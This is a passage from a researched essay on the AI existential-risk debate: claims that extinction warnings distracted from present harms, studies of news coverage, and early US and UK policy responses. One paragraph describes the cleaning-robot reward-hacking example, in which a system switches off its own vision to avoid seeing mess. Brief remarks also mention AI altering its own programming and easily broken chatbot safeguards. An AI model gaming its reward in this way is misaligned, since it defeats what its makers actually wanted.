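In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Their acronym covers the ideas they examine behind that ambition, which are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people building general AI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

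In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. Even if the history is right, an idea's origins can't show whether it is true or whether it changed a minister's mind. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is stronger. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should keep to defined tasks. This puts them closer to the signatories of the pause letter than either side usually admits, because the signatories also didn't want companies to build machines that nobody could control.

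The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, is more concerned with enforcement. In 2025, it argued that existential risk "took center stage" in 2023 and often "eclipsed the long list of material harms" that came from companies' control of AI. Governments could have passed laws against those harms or enforced existing ones without a theory of superintelligence, for example by suing landlords whose screening software discriminated against tenants.

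In his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O’Sullivan treats forecasts of general AI as a claim to power. He argues that a predicted arrival in 5 to 20 years is near enough to justify enormous investment now but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology become "humanity’s reluctant guardians". Meanwhile, he writes, handheld devices track Amazon's warehouse workers and monitor their bathroom breaks.

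O'Sullivan calls this sleight of hand "neither accidental nor benign", and his claim about intent is the hardest part of his argument to support. The emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2015 discuss beating Google, but they don't read like a plan to distract anyone. He could still be right about the effects of the forecasts even if no one intended them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked whether academic research gives officials good reason to worry about AI escaping control. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work, found 188 distinct publications and narrowed them to 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one. Many papers compared machines with humans in contests such as chess, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Many also gave numerical estimates for events that nobody can measure. Almost none discussed what a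 runaway AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and the companies that own them. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers should put first.

The review is a useful warning about weak papers, but its sample may not include the strongest arguments for concern. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but left them out. They also didn't measure distraction, and instead assumed that any resources spent on one possible future must come from another or from a present problem. Their political examples are uneven too. They say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, though Andreessen had dismissed that risk.

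### Three claims about distraction and capture

Critics often make claims about the public, lawmakers and companies in a single paragraph, though each claim needs different evidence. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", which is a claim about officials. They also complained that executives had met President Biden and made "toothless voluntary commitments", which is closer to a claim about who controls policy.

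| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The public worries less about present harms | Experiments, or surveys repeated before and after the warnings |
| Lawmakers do less about present harms | Records of hearings, laws, budgets and enforcement, plus a reason to blame the warnings for any change |
| Companies gain control of policy | Records of meetings, drafts and appointments, and rules that suit the companies better than the likely alternative |

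Any of these claims could be true without the others. Voters might stay angry about biased software while a committee spends the year on superintelligence. Companies could capture policy on present harms, for instance by writing the standard for a fair algorithm. A government that feared extinction might treat the companies as the danger and ignore their advice.

### What extinction headlines do to the public

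The claim about the public is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

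Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every study included every question.

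| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
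| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability that an effect this large would arise by chance, adjusted because testing many hypotheses will produce some flukes.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but there is no consistent sign that they made anyone less worried about immediate harms. In Study 2, worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42, as the critics would expect, and the result only just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The fall didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The Study 2 result was probably a fluke, though a reader who saw only that study could reasonably have thought otherwise.

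People in Study 3 also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. This fits the later message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which warnings about jobs had more effect on Americans than warnings about extinction.

The experiments have limits even as evidence about the public. By February 2024 everyone in the control group had lived through a year of extinction headlines, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the effect of the first wave in 2023. They also measured the effect of warnings but not of watching famous people argue about them.

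### Why lawmakers are different

Readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes's announcement and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

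A person filling in a survey can raise both ratings, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for its hearing, and a civil servant drafting rules for future models isn't drafting rules for hiring software. Officials also hear from lobbyists and advisers whom voters never meet. In Schiff's data from 2017 to 2019, the public's tweets about AI ethics had no clear effect on those of Congress, so steady public concern about bias wouldn't guarantee steady official work on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted.

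O'Shaughnessy (2023) makes the most concrete case that the dispute could draw lawmakers' attention to the wrong risks, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that summer covered only models more powerful than any then available. When Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, he said it was "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that urgent talk of superintelligence would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat.

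In these examples, officials and an executive concentrated on future systems, but that doesn't show that officials would otherwise have dealt with present ones. In the years before Altman testified, few members of Congress were thinking about extinction, and Congress still failed to pass a general privacy law.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals about future AI. Their second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, they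 ask whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction, and note that new money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. But people who feared AI helped found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, so the two explanations aren't entirely separate.

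They reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 extinction statement along with the executives. They add that executives dominate policy in many industries because they are rich and powerful, and usually do so by playing risks down, as the tobacco companies did. The second point is a good argument about where the executives' power came from. The first is less helpful, because signing a statement doesn't give a professor an executive's access to the president.

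Some writers find little evidence that companies frame debate around future risks. They point to Google's response when its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024. Its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. They also argue that frightening officials would be a risky way to avoid regulation. But a company's reaction to an embarrassing product is weak evidence of what it says to legislators, and Altman's testimony is at least one example of such framing.

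As evidence about politicians, they cite Governor Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan partly answers this by arguing that, although the order mentions civil rights and labour, its most forceful obligations fall on developers of the largest models. If he is right, counting the subjects in the order would not show this difference in force.

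The second premise depends on whether attention is a fixed quantity. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both. Some critics also see the two kinds of risk as connected. According to Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, work on present problems could also reduce long-term dangers, because a flawed and not very intelligent system could cause a disaster if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

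Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction. They still conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported", citing steady public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

They have shown only that the critics haven't proved their case, not that no distraction occurred. Their version of the argument also includes claims about hype and investment, which critics wouldn't need if they could prove that the warnings led politicians to neglect present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't disinterested, though their reasoning is easy to check.

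### Did the warnings serve the companies?

The AI Now Institute's best evidence of capture is what governments did once they took up safety. Most of the work was voluntary and led by industry. The American AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and worked with Scale AI, which supplies the industry. Some of this would have been hard to avoid, because only the developers had the most capable models. A government that wanted to test those models before release needed either the developers' help or a law requiring it.

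AI Now also notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and that, fifteen months later, he was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. It takes this as a sign that the companies never meant what they said in 2023. But the fight over SB 1047 also counts against the theory of capture. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to draft the bill, and large parts of the industry fought it. If talk of extinction mainly protected companies from regulation, they should have had less to fear from a bill based on it. The fight fits better with the narrower claim that companies were comfortable with the warnings as long as these led only to voluntary promises.

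Companies can also use the critics' argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Ng's accusation that large companies were spreading fear also suited Meta, which was releasing freely available models. Gebru and Clegg could therefore both complain about distraction while wanting very different things from governments. Asking which binding rules on present harms a speaker would support helps to distinguish these positions.

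### A fall in work on present harms

If the critics are right about lawmakers, governments probably did less about present harms after 2023 than before. They would have held fewer hearings on biased software and surveillance, brought fewer cases against companies that break existing law, and given less money to the officials who bring those cases.

A fall in present harms' share of official attention would be weaker evidence for this view, because ChatGPT increased the total attention given to AI. Suppose a legislature held 10 hearings on AI in 2022, all about present harms, and 25 in 2024, 15 of them about present harms. The share would have fallen from 100% to 60%, but the number of hearings on present harms would have risen by half. Critics could reply that without the warnings all 25 hearings would have been about present harms, but they would need some reason to think so.

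The European Commission proposed the AI Act's rules on present harms in 2021, so the rules' survival shows only that the warnings didn't displace work already under way. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and began attacking AI regulation in general, which would explain a later fall in work on present harms even if Hinton's and Musk's warnings had no effect. The fairest period to examine is therefore from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2024. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from both 2022 and 2023. A similar pair of surveys of national legislators could have helped by showing which AI problems they were spending their time on.

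## How news media reported the dispute

Most voters, and probably most legislators, learned about the dispute from the news rather than from Bostrom's book or the surveys of researchers. Repeated coverage of eminent people contradicting one another would have given them a reason to wait before acting on AI risk. Heavy coverage of extinction could also have left less room for stories about biased software. Researchers have measured newspaper coverage of AI in several countries, but rarely to study this dispute.

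### How much news was about losing control

The longest count of news about AI, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), draws on more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz pulled out about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated how optimistic the paragraph was and marked any specific hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

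Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, but that level was close to zero. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Some of those were probably mistakes, because a paragraph counted if even one reader marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were not about that subject. They also had a separate category for a "singularity" that replaces or kills people, so some mentions of extinction may have been counted there instead.

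The newspaper had reported the fear well before Musk took it up. A 2009 article describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, had helped lead that discussion, which made front-page news. Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, five years before Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book. The dispute did affect the language of the coverage, since "doomsday" is among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015.

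Studies of coverage in later years mostly counted extinction as part of a broader category. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) reported that 55% of American coverage between March and October 2020 presented AI as a tool of social progress, and 33% used a "Pandora's box" frame, in which a technology has catastrophic or uncontrollable effects. News in this frame can be about lost jobs or privacy as well as threats to human existence, so the 33% figure does not measure how much coverage was about extinction.

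The only large count of news coverage that treats existential risk as a separate category starts in 2022. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed and classified the negative effects of AI in each article.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any negative effect |
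|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share is about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers could download. GPT-4o's labels are rough. It put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of what human readers had found.

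A bigger problem is that an average over almost three years hides how different coverage was in the spring of 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement the public warning that was most successful at capturing media attention, and a minister who read the papers the week it came out would have had a very different impression from the one in the table. The count also weights a front-page story the same as a short item on a website.

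### Who got to speak

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of articles were tied to a company's products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of articles mentioned Musk.

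The British outlets regularly asserted that AI would transform some area of life, often without acknowledging that anyone disagreed about its effects. Many readers in 2018 may therefore have hardly noticed the dispute and come to see AI as a private commercial matter, with little for government to do. This gives officials a reason to wait, but a different one from the reason the delay view proposes. It is closer to the policy monopoly that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

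Canadian coverage seems to have been similar. Dandurand and colleagues, whose work Bruinsma and colleagues summarise, argue that the mainstream press there was reluctant to cover controversies about AI, which they call "freezing out". They link this reluctance to a national effort to promote Canada's AI industry and to journalists' weak position when interviewing technical experts. If they are right, disputes among scientists don't automatically become news, even in a country with many prominent AI scientists.

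The arguments were easier to find in Swedish newspapers, at least on the opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading papers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, 74 of which were actually about it. Three academics read them and noted whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

Of the 74 pieces, 11 were about long-term risk. People at universities wrote eight of those, and one mathematician wrote four. Computer scientists and politicians wrote none. When computer scientists wrote about risk, they focused on short-term risks, while most of the politicians' pieces made no argument about risk. The published figures for each group of authors don't quite add up, but the zero for politicians is clear enough. After ChatGPT's release, the number of pieces about short-term risks increased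 much more than the number about long-term risks.

That is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowded out everything else, though 74 articles from one country can't settle the question. One of the researchers had also taken part in the debate, co-writing a February 2023 article whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A colleague classified that article to avoid a conflict of interest.

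### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The British study found early signs that newspaper coverage of AI was dividing along political lines. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. But Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos report in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that a later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong evidence of polarisation.

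Allaham and colleagues compared news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period as their 27-country count. They used seven categories of risk and found 12,385 articles that reported some harm. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category in South Africa, where 44.6% of the articles mentioned them, compared with 25.1% in Israel. British and Australian outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation (38.0% and 38.6%). Officials in different countries were therefore reading news that emphasized different risks.

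For American outlets, the researchers also used ratings of political bias from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Risk in American articles | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but the two sides could mean nearly opposite things when they demanded action against biased AI. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini drew the American founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about Porscha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant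 because a facial recognition tool had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

In this study, extinction falls under the broader category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20% of the American articles. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that might destroy humanity or escape its control. In the 27-country count, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1% of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). The difference is small, and the American comparison includes only about 460 right-leaning articles.

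Both studies also miss many of the newspapers that officials are most likely to read. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had found for the six countries, partly because of paywalls.

These counts don't show whether coverage changed anyone's mind. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Support was lowest when the Pandora's box text came with menacing pictures, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Editors who illustrated stories about AI risk with a red-eyed robot may have made them more frightening than the text alone would have been.

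Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, combined an analysis of American coverage with an experiment in a representative national survey. They randomly varied both what a message said about AI and who delivered it, then measured support for regulation. This is the right design for studying elite cues, because a reader persuaded by Musk's warning in ordinary news may be responding to the argument or to Musk. But Mitts and Raviv chose messages on prominent themes from the previous year's news, which were racial bias in decisions, automation of jobs and the social effects of language models. They didn't include extinction, so the experiment doesn't show how people responded to Musk or Hinton on that subject.

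### Was it false balance?

When journalists can't judge who is right in a disagreement, they often quote each side and give them similar space. This is fair when expert opinion is divided, but otherwise it creates false balance, a misleading impression that experts are split.

Coverage of global warming is the standard example of balanced reporting that misleads. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that natural changes could explain the warming. Climate scientists were not nearly as evenly divided, so an article could report its sources accurately and still mislead readers about the science.

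Whether coverage of AI was falsely balanced depends on what AI researchers thought, and nobody had a good survey of them before 2016. Even with survey data, the answer varies by question. Far more researchers in the 2016 survey wanted to expand safety research than to cut it, so a story that quoted one supporter and one opponent would have exaggerated the opposition, much as the climate stories did. But researchers in the 2023 survey split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster or slower, so equal space for those two views would have been about right.

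News stories about whether AI could cause human extinction usually paired someone who warned of it with someone who dismissed it. This left out the typical researcher, who thought extinction unlikely but far from impossible and did not fit easily into a story about a feud.

Eminent AI scientists were on each side of the AI dispute. This also weakens the climate comparison, which depends on reporters having balanced scientists against people with weaker credentials.

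### One article from June 2018

Metz's account of the feud between Musk and Zuckerberg shows what a legislator could and couldn't learn from a well-reported article. The account ran on the front of the *New York Times* business section under the print headline "Moguls and Killer Robots".

Metz quotes eight people directly. Musk, Harris, Dafoe and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, are on the worried side. Zuckerberg, Brooks and Etzioni are sceptical, and Hassabis places himself between the two sides. Classing Dafoe and Selman as worried takes some judgement, since Dafoe says only that AI's risks have become a respectable subject, and Selman says that people can't understand the impact of the systems they are building. Metz also presents Bostrom, Gates and Hawking as worried, but doesn't quote them.

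The article is close to even by numbers, but Metz also writes that technology leaders and scientists who mock Musk "seem to be moving toward his point of view", and cites the safety groups at DeepMind and OpenAI. He reports that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. This is useful evidence that leading researchers can misjudge how fast their field is moving. On the other side, he quotes Etzioni's "fringe argument" remark without mentioning the survey results that contradicted it, so a reader would have had to guess who was right.

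Metz mainly frames the dispute as a personal feud, with a dinner, an insult on Twitter and a "tussle" at a conference in Palm Springs. He also uses science fiction, introducing Musk's fears with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The frame of unintended consequences is the most useful to a legislator because it presents AI as another product that its makers don't fully control, and governments have long experience of regulating such products. Metz uses this frame to connect OpenAI's boat-racing program to Facebook's troubles with privacy and misinformation.

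The article contains no proposed law, regulator or rule. It leaves out Musk's appeal to the governors in July 2017, the one moment when the feud was plainly about government, though it quotes his tweet about Zuckerberg from ten days later. The remedies it mentions are private ones. Google decides not to renew a Pentagon contract, laboratories set up safety teams, and Musk starts a company to connect brains to computers. Hassabis doesn't say what governments should do to prepare.

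The closest the article comes to giving legislators something to act on is a remark from Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that many AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand". A legislator could have asked whether companies should have to test or explain such systems before using them on the public. Such a requirement would have helped with software used in courts as well as with more powerful systems, but nobody in the article suggests it. All eight people quoted are men, and none represents people already harmed by AI, although Crawford had complained about this in the same newspaper two years earlier.

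A legislator who learned about the dispute mainly from articles like Metz's could have known who all the main figures were without knowing what to put in a bill. But one article cannot represent a decade of coverage. Metz had few concrete proposals to report, and reporters who covered the governors' meeting did tell readers that Musk wanted regulation.

### How the coverage bears on the four views

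The view that the dispute caused delay requires officials to have seen a divided field, and stories about the feud showed them one. But no study has counted these stories, and the British and Canadian research suggests that much coverage contained little argument of any kind. The share of articles about losing control of AI grew, which fits the idea that the dispute drew attention to AI risk, but the numbers were tiny and the growth began before the famous quarrels. In Schiff's data, coverage in the *New York Times* explained only a few per cent of the changes in Congress's attention to AI.

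The evidence better supports the view that events and interests mattered more. British reporters followed product announcements, and Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study which found that news coverage of generative AI jumped at major breakthroughs and policy debates. Many of these events also reflected companies' interests, since companies choose when to announce their products.

The article counts give little support to critics who say that extinction displaced present harms in the news. Articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by seven to one in the 27-country count, and *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) likewise found that the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's societal and economic effects. The evidence better supports the critics' complaint about industry's influence, though companies in Britain got coverage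 by promoting products rather than by warning of catastrophe.

The biggest gap in the evidence is for the years before 2022, for which few studies counted existential risk separately. Fast and Horvitz's data end in 2016. Imbrie and colleagues' data on the "Killer Robots" frame run to 2020, but that frame combines extinction with autonomous weapons, and the Pandora's box frame combines extinction with lost jobs. There is therefore no good count of existential risk coverage for the summer of 2017, when Musk and Zuckerberg were arguing in public. Researchers could apply the 27-country study's categories to newspaper archives from 2014 onwards and record whether each article mentioned possible government action.

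## What governments did about AI risk before ChatGPT

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a House of Commons committee each published a report on AI, and *Wired* published an online interview in which President Obama discussed superintelligence. Musk had warned about "summoning the demon" two years earlier. Officials in both countries had heard from worried and unworried experts, so their reports are good early evidence of how governments interpreted the dispute.

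### The White House report

A committee of federal officials wrote the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after five public workshops and 161 written comments. The report described the fear that machines might design ever better machines until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It noted that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to this possibility, but did not name them. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

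They gave two reasons. First, they wrote that private-sector experts agreed human-level general AI was at least decades away. Second, they argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, a government should work on the security, privacy and safety of existing systems and fund research on later ones.

The word "consensus" overstated how much experts agreed. In a footnote, the officials wrote that expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. So they knew that experts disagreed about dates, but they didn't give this as a reason to wait. They relied instead on a point they thought most experts accepted, and on a policy argument meant to hold whichever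 experts were right.

According to the National Science and Technology Council, people who submitted written comments generally agreed that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable "at this time". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts", and wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding to study how machines could learn what their users value, before serious problems arose. MIRI, which reprinted both comments, called the government's report "very promising" because it recommended the kind of long-term research that safety researchers wanted.

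The officials did take up part of Bostrom's problem, the risk that a machine will do what its makers rewarded instead of what they wanted. At their Pittsburgh workshop on safety, Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, told them about a paper he had written with colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, and if they let it experiment with mopping, it may put a wet mop into an electrical socket. The officials reproduced the paper's list of problems at length in a federal report, as questions for engineers and without any mention of extinction.

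The officials' argument that the same policies would suit a government whether or not it feared superintelligence was reasonable at the time, but it depended on danger arriving slowly enough for somebody to notice. A government that fears superintelligence will eventually want to know who is building what, and perhaps to be able to stop them, while an unworried government won't bother. The officials partly allowed for this by recommending that a federal subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior leaders, and by warning that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies secretive. One suggested milestone was a program that could apply what it learned from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French, or to writing poetry in Russian, all of which ChatGPT could later do. The administration had only three months left in office when it asked for the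 monitoring.

Obama's reasoning in *Wired* was similar. The magazine interviewed him with Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, according to MIT News. Besides remarking on Musk, he answered questions about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way" off, and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He also mentioned arguments that the problem was "a lot more complicated than people make it out to be". This is the clearest example from the period of an American leader voicing experts' doubts.

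The administration treated job losses differently. In the October report, officials noted that people disagreed over whether AI would affect the economy differently from earlier automation. In a follow-up report that December, the Executive Office of the President nevertheless called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out. Officials were evidently willing to recommend action despite the disagreement, on a harm that voters already recognised and agencies already had programmes to address.

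### The first hearing in Congress

Seven weeks after the White House report, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired what he believed was the first congressional hearing on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists five witnesses. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) mentions four of them: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

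Cruz opened by worrying that China or Russia might overtake the United States. Moore wanted to train a million high school students for the industry. The most common advice to the senators was to spend more on basic research, as one would expect from a panel made up largely of researchers.

Extinction did come up. Route Fifty (2016) reported that Cruz asked whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online", a reference to the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Musk's fear of summoning a demon was justified. Horvitz answered that nothing like Skynet was close to possible, but that it was worth working out now how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants". According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), Brockman thought general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away" and that questions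 people could answer now were more important. All the witnesses agreed that no threat was imminent, but that it was time to start thinking about possible threats.

The senators asked a panel of specialists a half-joking question and got much the same answer from each, so they didn't see the disagreement that newspaper readers saw. If they did nothing about existential risk afterwards, disagreement among the witnesses can't have been the reason.

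Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, also cited Musk's prediction that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. Riley's *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* quotes him wondering what would become of truck drivers who didn't want to retrain for computer work. Nelson pointed out that lost jobs had been a big subject in the recent election. Musk had warned politicians about several dangers, and Nelson picked the one his constituents were already talking about.

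Brockman was in the best position to press Musk's other worry at the Senate hearing, since Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Altman. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he instead asked for research money, more AI academics, public contests to measure progress, and regular talks between industry and government about safety. He argued that the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and that AI's designers shouldn't. He also wanted the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress. He proposed no legislation to address Musk's fears, such as a licence, a regulator or a limit on research. His written statement doesn't mention extinction, and it ends by saying that the best way to ensure a good future is "to invent it".

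Congress returned to the subject in 2018. In February, Representative Will Hurd began a series of three hearings aimed at keeping the United States "the world leader" in AI, according to insideHPC's *Intel and NVIDIA at Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Brockman testified again in June, at a hearing subtitled "With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility" in its charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). IPWatchdog (2018) reported that members wanted to understand how narrow AI differs from general AI and what researchers were doing to achieve general AI. Some members of Congress were asking about general AI, mostly to learn what it was, more than four years before ChatGPT.

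### Britain moves from "too soon" to "seriously"

British MPs received a written case for taking existential risk from AI seriously. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. But the committee's report that October, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), stressed transparency, bias and accountability, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016), some of whose researchers had given evidence.

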